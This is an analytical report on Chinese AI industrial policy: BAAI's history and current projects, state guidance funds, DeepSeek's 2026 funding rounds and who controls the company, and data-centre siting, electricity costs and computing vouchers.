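### How companies took the lead

Companies were ahead of the government-backed institutes in training compute as early as 2021. Inspur's Yuan 1.0 and Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan each used about as much compute as GPT-3 and more than four times as much as PanGu-α. In April 2023, Ding and Xiao judged BAAI to be perhaps the most prominent state-sponsored laboratory in advanced AI, which was reasonable at the time given its output over the previous two years.

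Tang, who led Wu Dao, had founded Zhipu, now known abroad as Z.ai, with his Tsinghua team in 2019, before the project began. Zhipu later worked on commercial uses for Wu Dao, and in 2021 it was among the companies in talks with BAAI about applying the first version. Wen Hui was the first model in the GLM line. Tsinghua, BAAI and Zhipu developed GLM-130B together, and Zhipu continued the series with models such as GLM-4.5, which has 355 billion parameters, 32 billion of them active. State funds later invested in Zhipu, so the work still had public support after it moved to a company.

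Jiang (2024), in *Beijing non-profit academy offers open-source AI tools*, reports that a number of Wu Dao researchers were leading prominent start-ups by June 2024. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) covers a summit on frontier AI that Tsinghua and Zhipu held in Beijing in January 2026, shortly after Zhipu's stock-market listing. ChinaTalk lists Tang, for Zhipu, and representatives of Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent as keynote speakers.

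The institutes would have struggled to keep up with company budgets. The $53.3 million that Beijing gave BAAI in 2018 and 2019 would now pay for a training run of 2.5 to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the rental prices in the first section. That is somewhat more compute than GPT-4 took, but it would leave no money for staff or experiments. Zhipu alone has reported spending about four times that sum on compute for research and development, and the large internet companies spend far more. ByteDance's Doubao-pro took over 350 times as much training compute as PanGu-α.

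### What the institutes do now

BAAI presented its current work at its annual conference in June 2026. 雷峰网's *2026北京智源大会开幕* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site, largely relays BAAI's own account. One of the main projects is FlagOS, shared software for AI chips. Chinese chipmakers use incompatible software, so a company that wants to run ten models on 32 kinds of chip could need 320 separate adaptations. With a common software layer, each model and each chip needs only one adaptation, for a total of 42.

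FlagOS 2.1 supports 32 chips from 18 makers, but its communication library, which moves data between chips, covers only 12 of those makers. That limits FlagOS's use for training, which depends on fast data transfer across a whole cluster. BAAI counts 375,000 downloads, but downloads do not show whether any company trains large models with the software.

The academy also pays outside programmers to improve it. BAAI's *Over a Thousand Developers Pursue the Dream of Open Computing!* (2026) describes a contest with more than 1,100 participants and a prize fund of 2 million yuan over several seasons. In one part, contestants wrote the basic mathematical routines that models need on each chip, and in another they tried to make Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, a small language model, run faster.

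BAAI still trains its own models, mostly for purposes other than general conversation. Emu3, which handles text, images and video by predicting the next token, appeared in *Nature* in January 2026. Another model analyses brain signals and comes with a dataset of more than a trillion tokens. Others help to find drugs or control robots, and an early one called Physis is meant to predict how physical scenes will change. BAAI claims that several of these are the first or largest of their kind in the world. It has released more than 200 open models and counts over a billion downloads, compared with the 47 million that Jiang reported for its language models two years earlier.

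Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed institute founded in 2020, develops the InternLM series of open-weight models. It also runs the CompassRank and CompassArena leaderboards, which compare Chinese models. Epoch AI used both leaderboards to look for Chinese models whose training might have exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP. It examined every model that scored above models known to have used slightly less, such as Yi-Lightning and Llama 3 70B.

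The institutes also bring researchers and companies together. According to 雷峰网, BAAI expected more than 200 experts and over 40 company founders, chief executives and chief scientists at its 2026 conference. Meta, Nvidia, Harvard and MIT took part alongside Alibaba, Tencent and the main Beijing universities.

University researchers with public grants continue to work on very large training systems. *BaGuaLu-2* (Zhai, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) describes a Tsinghua-led group's system that addresses a weakness of mixture-of-experts training. The router sometimes sends too many tokens to experts on the same chip, which then runs out of memory and stops the run. In the group's tests, the load was clearly uneven in 2.9% of training steps and peaked at 2.6 times the average. A restart took 284 seconds, as long as 16 normal steps. The system adjusts its memory use during the run to avoid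 these crashes, and it trained models 13% to 14% faster on average than two rival systems.

The largest test used 12,288 GPUs from a vendor that Zhai and colleagues do not name. Together, the GPUs have the same peak speed on 16-bit numbers as about 6,000 H100s. The system reached 35% of that peak while training a model with about a trillion parameters, 35 billion of them active. At that rate, the cluster would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, nearly five times the training compute of DeepSeek-V3 but about 3% of Grok 4's. The experiments tested the training software and did not produce a finished model for users.

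### Did the institutes fail, or did they do their job?

BAAI did want to be at the frontier. In 2021 its chair, Zhang Hongjiang, said that the way to artificial general intelligence was "big models and big computer". Ding and Xiao considered the academy China's most ambitious project explicitly aimed at general intelligence. BAAI fell behind in that effort within a few years. Its leaders would answer that language models are no longer the frontier that matters and that models of the physical world come next. Physis is only at version 0.1, so it is too early to tell whether that approach will succeed.

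The academy's original task was broader. Xinhua reported in 2019 that it aimed to attract and train researchers, set up joint laboratories with companies and universities, and build open platforms. By this standard BAAI did well for its cost. Zhipu's GLM models began as part of Wu Dao, and other researchers from the project later led start-ups. BAAI also claims to have incubated several companies, though it has an interest in taking credit for them.

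The evidence does not support crediting BAAI with the whole industry, though it is hard to say how much of it would exist without BAAI. Tang's group at Tsinghua had been building research databases since 2006 and had already founded Zhipu when Wu Dao began. Baidu and Inspur reached GPT-3's scale with their own models, and DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund. BAAI probably helped Chinese language models develop sooner by giving researchers money and machines before most investors were interested.

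Its current work on chip software may be a better use of a public institute than competing with companies on model size. Companies have less reason to pay for software that works across different makers' chips, because a chipmaker gains little from making its rivals' chips easier to use.

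## How does public money reach Chinese AI companies?

Most public money reaches Chinese AI companies through investment funds that buy shares in them. Governments provide the initial capital for these funds, and other investors add to it. State-owned enterprises such as China Mobile also invest directly. Thousands of small firms have received state investment, but DeepSeek took no outside investment until 2026 because its founder's hedge fund financed it. State investors have since supplied roughly 19% of the 156 billion yuan ($23 billion) that DeepSeek reportedly raised in two funding rounds.

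### From the central budget to a company

The newest large guidance fund, as these state-seeded funds are called, is the national venture capital guidance fund. According to Xinhua's *China unveils national venture capital guidance fund to boost innovation* (2025), the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, and the Ministry of Finance launched it in December 2025. Its money reaches companies in four steps:

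1. The central government puts 100 billion yuan ($14 billion) into a national fund company.
2. That company invests in three regional funds, for the areas around Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou–Hong Kong. Local governments, state-owned enterprises, financial institutions and private investors can join them.
3. The regional funds invest in sub-funds, which private venture capital firms typically run and which raise more money of their own.
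4. The sub-funds' managers choose companies and buy shares in them.

The state fund aims to mobilise 1 trillion yuan, according to Caixin Global's *China Launches $14 Billion State Fund to Back Strategic Tech Industries* (2025), so each yuan from the central government should attract nine more. If a company later lists on a stock exchange or finds a buyer, the sub-fund sells its shares and passes the proceeds back up the chain of investors.

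The added money, which officials call "social capital", often comes from other parts of the state, although the term suggests private investors. It covers all money from outside government budgets, according to a translator's note in *Guiding Opinions of the General Office of the State Council* (2025), the central government's rules for such funds. That includes investment by state-owned enterprises and state banks, so a fund could meet its target for social capital without any private money.

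Governments delegate in this way partly to get the expertise of professional investors, but they don't always give up control over investment decisions. Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* describes government fund managers who veto investments or pick companies themselves, although they are formally only investors in someone else's fund.

### How large are the funds?

The sums in press reports measure different things. A target is what a fund aims to raise, committed capital is what investors have promised, and paid-in capital is what they have transferred. Wang puts the committed capital of all guidance funds at 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.1 trillion) at the end of 2024, but this includes infrastructure partnerships. Without them, 2,023 funds had commitments of 6.44 trillion yuan, 62% of their combined target of 10.39 trillion. Their paid-in capital may be much lower.

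| Fund | Launched | Size (yuan) | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Fund, phase I | 2014 | 138.7 billion | Reported fund size |
| Big Fund, phase II | 2019 | 204 billion | Reported fund size |
| Big Fund, phase III | 2024 | 344 billion | Registered capital, a form of commitment |
| National AI fund | January 2025 | 60 billion | Reported fund size, partly from Big Fund III |
| National venture capital guidance fund | December 2025 | 100 billion | Central government's contribution to a planned 1 trillion |

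The Big Fund, formally the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, is the state's main investor in chipmaking. The Ministry of Finance and the state-run China Development Bank supplied most of its initial funding. It has bought shares in the chipmaker SMIC, the memory maker YMTC and several chip equipment makers. Its three phases total about 687 billion yuan, or nearly $100 billion.

The National AI Industry Investment Fund has 60 billion yuan. Cao reports in *New AI fund in China to pour US$8 billion into early-stage projects* that it is a joint venture between the Big Fund and Guozhi Investment, a state-backed company that manages the new fund. Part of its money comes from the Big Fund's third phase, so adding its 60 billion yuan to that phase's 344 billion would count some money twice. The fund invests in computing power, algorithms, data and applications, and its priorities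 include robots, so only part of its money goes to developers of large language models.

Registered commitments to the venture fund's three regional arms fall short of the amounts announced. The NDRC put each arm at more than 50 billion yuan, according to China Daily's *Venture capital guidance funds projected to empower tech innovation firms* (2025). *The establishment of three sub-funds of the National Venture Capital Guidance Fund* (2025) cites company records listing 29.6 billion, 47.1 billion and 45.1 billion yuan. These total about 122 billion yuan, compared with at least 150 billion announced and 1 trillion planned.

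Large companies spend more on AI than the National AI fund does. China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* (2025) cites a forecast that technology companies and the three big telecoms operators would invest 490 billion yuan in AI in 2025. The fund's 60 billion yuan, which it will invest over several years, is about an eighth of that. The comparison understates state spending, though, because the telecoms operators are state-owned.

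### Why the state became the main investor

Foreign investors paid for much of China's early internet industry, including Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu. In 2018 foreign investors took part in deals worth 54.8% of Chinese venture investment. Wang reports that this share had fallen to roughly 20% by 2023, as relations between China and the United States worsened.

In August 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on outbound investment. It bans some American investments in Chinese AI, chip and quantum companies, and requires investors to notify the government of others. Many firms had already split off their Chinese arms or left China by the time the order took effect in January 2025. Funds that raise money in dollars accounted for nearly 14% of Chinese venture fundraising in 2021 and barely 1% by early 2025.

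Private Chinese money was shrinking as well. In 2018, new rules on asset management restricted the wealth products that had been the largest domestic source of private funds. In 2021, regulators fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan and began a wider campaign against internet companies. The ride-hailing company DiDi had to leave the New York Stock Exchange, and other Chinese companies risked delisting under an American auditing law. Venture investors make most of their profit when a company lists, so losing access to the New York market made Chinese start-ups less attractive to them.

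By 2024, venture fundraising was at its lowest in almost a decade, and state-owned investors supplied 82% of new money for funds. In *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips*, Chen (2026) cites similar figures from the data provider Zerone, with the state's share of committed capital rising from just under 79% in 2021 to over 90% in 2025.

These dates make it hard to attribute most of the change to the American order. The state already supplied more than three quarters of the money two years before Biden signed it, and most of the fall in foreign participation had also happened by then. The order probably sped up the last part of foreign investors' withdrawal. State spending also may not have risen as fast as the state's share, which goes up whenever other investors leave.

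Wang argues that the rule will make little difference to Chinese AI because companies there do not lack funding. She notes that it is also meant to deny them the contacts, management advice and prestige that American investors bring. The 2026 funding rounds support her point about funding, at least for the best-known developers.

### Terms that shorten the horizon

National guidance funds nominally invest for 15 to 20 years, but Wang finds that by the time the money reaches a company, the company's investors often want results within three to five years. She draws on published data and interviews with Chinese investors and employees, most of them anonymous.

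Local officials change posts every three to five years, and their promotion depends on what they can show by then. Many therefore attach a local reinvestment duty to funding, which obliges a company to bring money back to the area that funded it, for instance by opening an office or plant there. This suits a manufacturer that needs another factory, but it is awkward for a developer of large models, because a training run needs its chips in one tightly connected cluster and money from five cities could come with five separate obligations.

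Private managers have their own reasons to hurry. More than 80% of Chinese venture and private-equity deals contain a redemption clause, under which the company must buy back an investor's shares, with interest, if it misses a target such as a date for listing. This lets the investor keep a shareholder's gains if the company does well, but demand repayment like a lender if it misses the target. Suppose a fund invests 100 million yuan in a company that must list within five years or buy back the shares with 8% annual interest. If the company fails to list, it owes about 147 million yuan, probably when it has little cash.

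In about two thirds of cases the founder is personally liable too. Funds that need to repay their own investors have begun to pursue founders' assets, and founders who cannot pay can be put on a national blacklist of debtors. Guidance from the Supreme People's Court requires investors to use a buyback right within six months of the missed target, so a fund that might have waited now has a reason to claim its money before others do.

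A founder in this position has good reason to prefer a product that sells soon over several years of uncertain research. The clauses probably matter less to the strongest developers, who can refuse them.

The central government has tried to loosen some of these terms. In rules issued in January 2025, it encouraged local governments to reduce or drop reinvestment ratios and asked evaluators not to judge a fund by the loss on a single project or year. It also said that sub-funds should generally invest directly in projects, to avoid too many layers. In January 2026, the NDRC and three ministries added a national framework of 14 measures. *China Issues First National Framework for Gov't Investment Funds* (Zhu, 2026) describes the framework as an attempt to prevent waste and near-identical investments in different regions. The rules don't change officials' career incentives, so their effect may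 be modest.

### What government investors picked

*Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) is the most thorough study of where this money goes. It combines two commercial investment databases with China's company registry. Only 27% of the money goes directly from a government fund to an operating company, so the study follows each investment through up to four layers of funds, which accounts for more than 90% of the total.

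The data cover 1,863 government funds with capital of $912 billion by mid-2023, along with 6,514 intermediate funds and 45,419 companies. To find AI companies, the researchers searched the registry for words such as "machine learning", "robotics" and "big data", which turned up about 1.4 million firms. Of these, 9,623 (less than 1%) had received government venture money since 2000. They received $184 billion in total, or about $19 million each on average.

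Private funds cluster in rich coastal provinces, while government funds are spread more evenly and are relatively common in poorer regions. The two types of fund also chose different companies. Beraja and colleagues used the number of major software products a firm had made as a sign of its quality. At the time of investment, privately backed firms had produced three times as much software as government-backed ones.

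Afterwards, the output of the government-backed firms grew by around 500% by the end of 2023, faster than that of the privately backed firms, which still produced more in total. Part of the difference in growth may be because the government-backed firms started from a lower output. A firm that goes from one product to six grows by 500%, while one that goes from three to fifteen grows by 400% but adds more than twice as many products.

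Of the 4,115 AI firms that received both government and private investment, about 71% received government money first. Private funds were more likely to follow when a government fund had invested in the company directly than when it had invested through another fund. The effect was strongest for firms that had produced little software. Beraja and colleagues conclude that private investors treat the government's choice as information, perhaps about which firms will fit future policy. They acknowledge that political connections could produce the same pattern.

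The chosen firms outgrew similar firms without funding, which is evidence against the view that officials mostly waste money on favourites. The results don't establish that the investment paid off, because the researchers could not randomly assign funding and software counts don't measure profit or quality. Beraja and colleagues leave open whether the gains justify the cost.

The study is also a weak guide to frontier training. Its data end in 2023, the year DeepSeek was founded, and most of the firms it covers never meant to train a large model. The $19 million average would pay for well under a tenth of the $320 million to $650 million training run described in the first section.

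### DeepSeek's two funding rounds

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, initially paid for the company mainly through his hedge fund, High-Flyer, without any money from guidance funds. He refused outside investors at first. Tech Times' *China's State AI Fund Backs DeepSeek in Up-to-$4 Billion Round* (2026) reports that he changed his mind so he could give employees shares, after rivals began hiring away his researchers.

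DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, secured his own position beforehand. In April 2026, company records showed that his direct stake had risen from 1% to 34% and that he controlled all the votes, according to World Journal's *DeepSeek增資 創辦人梁文鋒持股從1％飆至34％*.

In May, several outlets reported that a state fund would lead DeepSeek's first outside funding round, but they disagreed about which one. Tech Times named the National AI fund and said the Big Fund would also take part. The Next Web's *China’s Big Fund is now leading the DeepSeek round* named the Big Fund as the leader, while Cheng (2026), in *State-backed investors eye nation's top AI startups*, described the Big Fund as still in talks.

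The round closed in June, and the Big Fund did not lead it. Liang was the largest investor, contributing about 20 billion of the roughly 50 billion yuan raised, according to an unnamed source cited in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026). Tencent reportedly invested 10 billion and the battery maker CATL 5 billion. The National AI fund invested 1 billion, which accounts for the entire 2% that state investors reportedly supplied.

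In July, DeepSeek told prospective investors that it was suspending its second funding round, days after comments about competition with the United States, widely attributed to Liang, had gone viral. Fan and Li (2026) reported this in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, citing people familiar with the matter. The talks later resumed, and DeepSeek raised its target from 50 billion yuan to about 100 billion, partly because chips had become more expensive. It reportedly raised 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion). OpenAI and Anthropic have each raised more than $100 billion.

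State investors supplied about 27% of DeepSeek's second funding round, according to *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* by The Information, which obtained details of the deal. 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026) summarises those details in Chinese. State investors put in 1 billion yuan in the first round and about 28.5 billion in the second. Their combined 29.5 billion is 19% of the roughly 156 billion yuan raised across both rounds.

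#### Who counts as a state investor?

The Information's list includes the National AI fund, China Mobile, China Telecom, the insurer China Life and two investment banks, CICC and CITIC Securities. The National AI fund again contributed 1 billion yuan, and the others put in between 2 billion and 8 billion yuan each.

Under a stricter definition that left out CITIC Securities, the state's share of the second round would fall to about 19%. CITIC Securities invested about 8 billion yuan, but Reuters reported in September that DeepSeek had hired it to prepare a stock-market listing, so the investment may be ordinary banking business.

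The public share of the investment in DeepSeek would be higher under a broader definition. SMIC, a state-owned chipmaker, also invested, but the amount is not public. So did private venture firms such as Monolith and IDG Capital, and some of the money they manage may come from the state, as most new venture money in China does. Beraja and colleagues traced the sources of money behind investors in earlier deals, but no one has published a comparable figure for DeepSeek.

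#### Who keeps control?

Most outside investors in DeepSeek's first funding round put their money in a limited partnership that Liang manages, not in DeepSeek itself. They share in any profit but cannot vote, and they cannot sell for five years unless DeepSeek goes public sooner. Reuters' *China's AI startup DeepSeek closes over $7b funding with unusual deal structure* (2026) relays The Information's report that only the National AI fund bought shares in DeepSeek directly, with voting rights and no lock-up.

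The second round used a similar vehicle, Hangzhou Chengyan, which holds 17.3% of DeepSeek. The vehicle's manager is a company 99% owned by Liang. ITHome's *DeepSeek 新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* reports an estimate that Liang still owns about 67% of DeepSeek, directly and indirectly. Some state investors reportedly stayed out because they would not accept the structure.

At the reported valuations, the National AI fund's two investments would have bought about 0.4% of DeepSeek. The fund can't outvote Liang, though the state may influence the company in other ways.

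#### Filings and unnamed sources

DeepSeek has not published the size or terms of either round. Many of the numbers come from journalists' unnamed sources, but official records support some of them.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| First round of about 50 billion yuan, 20 billion of it from Liang | Unnamed sources |
| Valuation of about 351 billion yuan in the first round | Calculated from an investor's stock-exchange filing |
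| State share of 2%, then 27% | Deal details obtained by The Information |
| Names of the second-round investors and their shares of the vehicle | Company registry |
| Second round of 105.5 billion yuan | Unnamed sources, consistent with the registry |
| Limits on votes and sales in the first round | The Information, via Reuters |

The stock-exchange filing is from Anhui Korrun, a luggage maker that had invested in a fund with an indirect stake in DeepSeek. AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (2026) reports that the fund paid 2.9 billion yuan for 0.8265% of the company, which implies a valuation of about 351 billion yuan. Jiang's source put the company's value after the round at about 400 billion. The difference of about 50 billion is the size of the round, so the lower figure may be the value before the new investment.

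Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* notes that the registry does not disclose how much the second round raised. It does give each investor's percentage, which allows a check. Tencent has 9.5653% of the vehicle, and The Information reports that it paid 10 billion yuan:

10 billion ÷ 0.095653 ≈ 104.5 billion yuan

If the National AI fund again invested its 1 billion yuan directly, adding that to the vehicle's 104.5 billion gives exactly the reported total of 105.5 billion. China Mobile and CITIC Securities each hold 7.65% of the vehicle, or 8 billion yuan, which matches the top of the reported range for state investors. The press figures for the second round therefore look sound, but this check depends on Tencent's 10 billion being correct.

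### Moonshot and Zhipu

State investors also put money into other leading developers after private investors had done so. Alibaba and Tencent already held shares in Moonshot AI before its latest funding round in May 2026. Cheng reports that Meituan's venture arm led that round. The new investors included China Mobile, a Beijing city AI fund and a fund under Shanghai's state-owned Guosheng Group. Moonshot had raised more than $3.9 billion since the start of the year.

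Zhipu, which began at Tsinghua, has had public support for longer and can now also raise money on the stock market. Jiang put its market value at $95 billion in June 2026, compared with $30 billion for Moonshot at its last valuation. Zhipu's share price has since fallen considerably, partly because early investors sold when their lock-up periods ended.

DeepSeek and Moonshot attracted private investment before government investment, whereas in Beraja and colleagues' data the government mostly invested first. By 2026 these developers had little need for a government investor to vouch for them, but state-owned companies can still offer them useful things besides cash. A researcher quoted by Cheng expects China Mobile to give Moonshot steadier access to computing and help it reach hundreds of millions of telecoms customers.

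### Does the electric-car precedent fit?

Critics say this system wastes money because everyone invests in the same thing. When Beijing names a priority, local governments redirect their funds towards it, and private investors follow because state support makes the sector look safe. By mid-2023, after ChatGPT's release, China had at least 130 large language models, many of them nearly identical. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, called this "a significant waste of resources, particularly computing power". Humanoid robots followed the same pattern. Start-ups in robotics and related fields raised roughly 50 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2025, and more than 150 manufacturers entered the market within two years. An essay in The Wire China also describes widespread corruption in the state chip funds that preceded the National AI fund, though it argues that China's approach has since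 changed.

Some of the evidence for waste is weaker than it looks. Wang cites about 80,000 AI companies that dissolved or deregistered within two years. If the registry still held about 1.4 million AI firms, the number Beraja and colleagues found, that is about 6% of them, which would not be unusual for small companies.

Wang defends the system by arguing that it has worked before. About 500 electric-vehicle ventures started in China between 2015 and 2019, with help from subsidies, tax breaks and easy local licences. Around 400 closed after subsidies began to shrink in 2020. The survivors had learned to build cars cheaply, and in 2025 BYD sold 2.26 million battery-electric cars, against Tesla's 1.64 million. Most investors in the failed companies lost money, but China gained a leading export industry. Even so, analysts expect only 15 of the remaining 129 electric and hybrid brands to be financially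 viable by 2030.

The comparison holds up fairly well for cheap and widely used AI models. Competition cut the price of using Chinese models by more than 90%. According to Wang, Chinese models accounted for about 41% of downloads in March 2026 on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. When developers fail, their engineers move to other companies, and anyone can build on the open-weight models they released.

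Frontier training rewards concentration more than carmaking does. A hundred carmakers can each run a factory and learn from it, but if a hundred AI developers split the available chips evenly, none could train a frontier model. If the National AI fund divided its entire $8.2 billion equally among 130 developers, each would get about $63 million, at most a fifth of the cost of the example run. A company training at that scale would also need about $3 billion to $7 billion for research and development compute, so the whole fund could support only one or two such companies.

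Money is also less useful to Chinese AI developers than it was to Chinese carmakers. The carmakers could draw on a dense network of domestic suppliers, while AI developers compete for a limited supply of advanced chips. Extra investment therefore partly raises the price of chips instead of increasing their number.

DeepSeek built V3 and R1 with a hedge fund's money, and Alibaba and ByteDance have their own revenue, so government guidance funds don't appear to have created the leading models. The funds probably did more for chipmakers and for small companies that apply AI.

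In 2026, state-owned companies put large sums into a few developers that had already proved themselves. This looks less like the electric-car method of seeding hundreds of newcomers, and it suits frontier training better. China Mobile's reported 8 billion yuan for DeepSeek is four times what the National AI fund has invested in the company over both rounds.

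## How does the Chinese state build and share out data centres?

The Chinese government chooses the regions where large data centres should go, relies on state telecoms companies to link them, and pays part of smaller AI companies' computing bills. Technology companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance probably build or rent most of the clusters that train the leading Chinese models. The state mainly contributes land, electricity and network connections to those clusters.

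### Eastern Data, Western Computing

Most Chinese demand for computing comes from east coast cities, where land and power are expensive. In February 2022 the NDRC, the economic planning agency, launched Eastern Data, Western Computing, a programme to process the east's data in cheaper regions. The programme set up eight national hubs and ten data centre clusters across fourteen provinces.

Some of the hubs are in the east, because services that respond instantly work best close to their users. Xinhua's *China's integrated computing network spurs new industrial opportunities* (2026) counts 36 data centres in Langfang, an hour's drive from Beijing. Training can happen much further away, because no user is waiting for an answer, the developer copies its data to the site only once, and the chips then exchange data mainly with one another.

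The best-known site is Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia. It is less than two hours from Beijing by train, and outside air can cool its servers for nearly ten months a year. *Once known for grasslands and volcanoes, Ulanqab is emerging* (Zhang, 2026) reports 109 signed projects with a total investment of more than 700 billion yuan ($103 billion).

An unnamed executive told Olcott and Wu of the Financial Times, whose report Al Bayan carried in Arabic, that companies had committed to about 15 gigawatts of capacity in Ulanqab. Much less was running in 2025, when the city's computing industry used 4.3 billion kilowatt-hours, an average of about half a gigawatt, according to Global Times' *Inside China's 'unlikely' AI computing hub*. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's Horinger campus costs $38 billion per gigawatt, including chips. At that rate, the 700 billion yuan investment total would pay for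 less than 3 gigawatts. Either most of the 15 gigawatts is still an intention, or the investment total leaves out most of the chips.

### What cheap electricity is worth

Data centres in Ulanqab pay about 0.358 yuan per kilowatt-hour, compared with about 0.80 yuan in Beijing. The price is low mainly because Inner Mongolia has a surplus of electricity, with 117 gigawatts of wind power and about 130 gigawatts of fossil-fuel plants, mostly coal. The authorities also reduce costs by letting some projects connect power plants directly to data centres, which avoids the fees for using the state grid.

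The example run in the first section, with 100,000 H100s for 90 days, uses about 300 million kilowatt-hours including cooling. Its electricity bill depends on the location:

| Location | Price per kilowatt-hour | Electricity for the run |
|---|---|---|
| Ulanqab | 5.3 cents | $16 million |
| United States, industrial average (2024) | 8.34 cents | $25 million |
| Beijing | 11.8 cents | $35 million |

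Moving the run from Beijing to Ulanqab saves nearly $20 million, or 3% to 6% of the cost of renting the chips. Ulanqab's advantage over the United States in electricity costs disappears if its chips are less efficient. With the 2.5-fold gap in computing per watt described earlier, the electricity for each operation costs about 60% more in Ulanqab than at an average American site with Nvidia's latest chips.

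The amount of power available matters more than its price. Jeremy Wallace of Johns Hopkins University reports in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) that China added 315 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2025, up from 55 gigawatts in 2021. If those panels average 15% of their rated power over the year, they supply about 47 gigawatts, almost twice the 24 gigawatts of data centres that SemiAnalysis says are operating in China.

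The United States has 56 gigawatts of data centres in operation, but Olcott and Wu say power supply and grid connections are among the main obstacles to building more. They expect many centres in Ulanqab to take 12 to 18 months to build, compared with 18 to 24 months in the United States. China has another 50 gigawatts of data centres under construction or announced, though filling these centres with advanced chips will be difficult.

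Construction is also cheaper, but it is hard to tell by how much. Goldman Sachs estimates that building in Ulanqab costs about 20% less than in large Chinese cities. CBS News' *While many Americans resist, China embraces AI data center boom* cites a far bigger difference, with Chinese data centres costing about a fifth as much as American ones. That figure is very unlikely to include chips, which are the largest expense and cost Chinese companies more.

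### One network for many data centres

The government also wants customers to be able to use these scattered sites as if they were one large cloud. In outline, its national integrated computing network should work like this:

1. Data centres report which chips they have and how busy they are.
2. A customer orders computing through a shared platform.
3. Scheduling software finds a centre with suitable free chips and sends the job there.
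4. The centre runs the job and returns the result.

Monitoring has advanced furthest. By the end of March 2026, a national platform covered 1,370 of China's 1,880 exaflops of AI computing, according to CGTN (2026), a state broadcaster. An account from the People's Government of Hunan Province calls this monitoring a precondition for scheduling, so officials can see about 72% of capacity but can't necessarily assign work to it.

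Some trading of computing capacity has begun. Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026) reports that the national service platform has more than 10,000 business users and over 200 suppliers. More than 70 data links connect the main hubs with regions that need their capacity.

The state telecoms companies are central to the network because they run both long-distance fibre and data centres. China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom are developing the shared cloud platform with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) reports that China Mobile is also building data-centre parks of a gigawatt or more.

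These companies may soon run many more data centres. In June 2026, Bloomberg Law's *China Preps $295 Billion Plan to Fund Nationwide AI Buildout* reported, citing unnamed sources, that a draft plan would spend about 2 trillion yuan on data centres over five years, with state firms operating most of them. The Insider's *Китай потратит $295 млрд на сеть дата-центров, чтобы вытеснить Nvidia*, a Russian summary, adds that most of the money would come from government debt and that the centres would form a single network by 2028.

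Trivium China's *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) points out that officials had already projected the same USD 295 billion (2 trillion yuan) in January 2025. Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the NDRC forecast twice that amount, 4 trillion yuan of new direct investment between 2026 and 2030, mainly from enterprises. The two figures may be compatible, since the 2 trillion yuan leaves out investment by private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent.

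#### The 15th Five-Year Plan

China's legislature approved the 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets policy for 2026 to 2030, in March 2026. Besides the national network, its measures on computing include:

- central coordination of where data centres go, so that construction is "orderly";
- exploring very large AI clusters;
- government purchases of computing services, and support for leasing;
- siting data centres together with clean power;
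- lower computing costs for small and medium-sized firms;
- wider use of public cloud services.

Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, writing in the DigiChina collection, sees these measures as a response to American export controls. She argues that the state can do little to speed up chip research but can get more work out of the chips China already has.

*China's 2030 roadmap puts 6G and computing networks in focus* (2026) reports that a government roadmap from November 2026 sets a target of clusters with more than 10,000 accelerators. If these are Huawei chips like the ones at Horinger, 10,000 of them equal about 7,200 H100s. China already has 52 centres above that size, and a frontier run needs a cluster many times larger.

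### Vouchers for computing time

Many Chinese cities give AI companies vouchers for renting computing power. American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* reports that these typically cover 30% to 60% of the cost of renting data-centre time to train a model, and that a standard voucher is worth $140,000 to $200,000. The NDRC encouraged the practice in December 2023, and cities now compete to offer more generous vouchers.

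Hangzhou, where DeepSeek and Alibaba are based, pays up to 60% of the bill, with individual vouchers of up to $1.1 million. Suppose a start-up there rents chips to train a model and gets the maximum on both counts. It reaches the limit when its bill is:

$1.1 million ÷ 0.60 ≈ $1.83 million

At $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, the range in the first section, that bill covers 610,000 to 1.2 million chip-hours, of which the city pays for 370,000 to 730,000. With the full total, the start-up could run about 280 to 570 H100-class chips for 90 days, which at 40% utilisation gives roughly 0.9 to 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is at least a quarter of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3 and several times the amount used for GPT-3.

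A voucher like this can help a small developer significantly, but the same $1.1 million would cover less than 0.4% of the rental cost of the 100,000-chip example run.

Vouchers also influence which chips companies choose. Beijing refunds 40% of the cost of computing on Chinese-made chips and 30% on foreign ones, so the Chinese option can be priced up to 17% higher for the same work without costing more after the refund. Shanghai subsidises training more heavily, covering 80% of the fees.

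### Idle data centres during a chip shortage

Local governments responded to the national plans by building too much. Wang reports that more than 500 data-centre projects were proposed in 2023 and 2024, many of them outside the west. Many facilities have since stood idle or run at 20% to 30% of capacity, and more than 100 projects were dropped. Schaefer explains that local governments raced to meet digitalisation targets, often without checking whether the grid could supply the power or whether anyone wanted the computing.

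Utilisation figures are easy to misread because they mix different kinds of machine. The Star's *China sees glut of AI data centres* (2024) cites a government-linked estimate of less than 5% utilisation for privately held servers, but the estimate refers to the servers' central processors, so it is weak evidence of how much AI chips are used.

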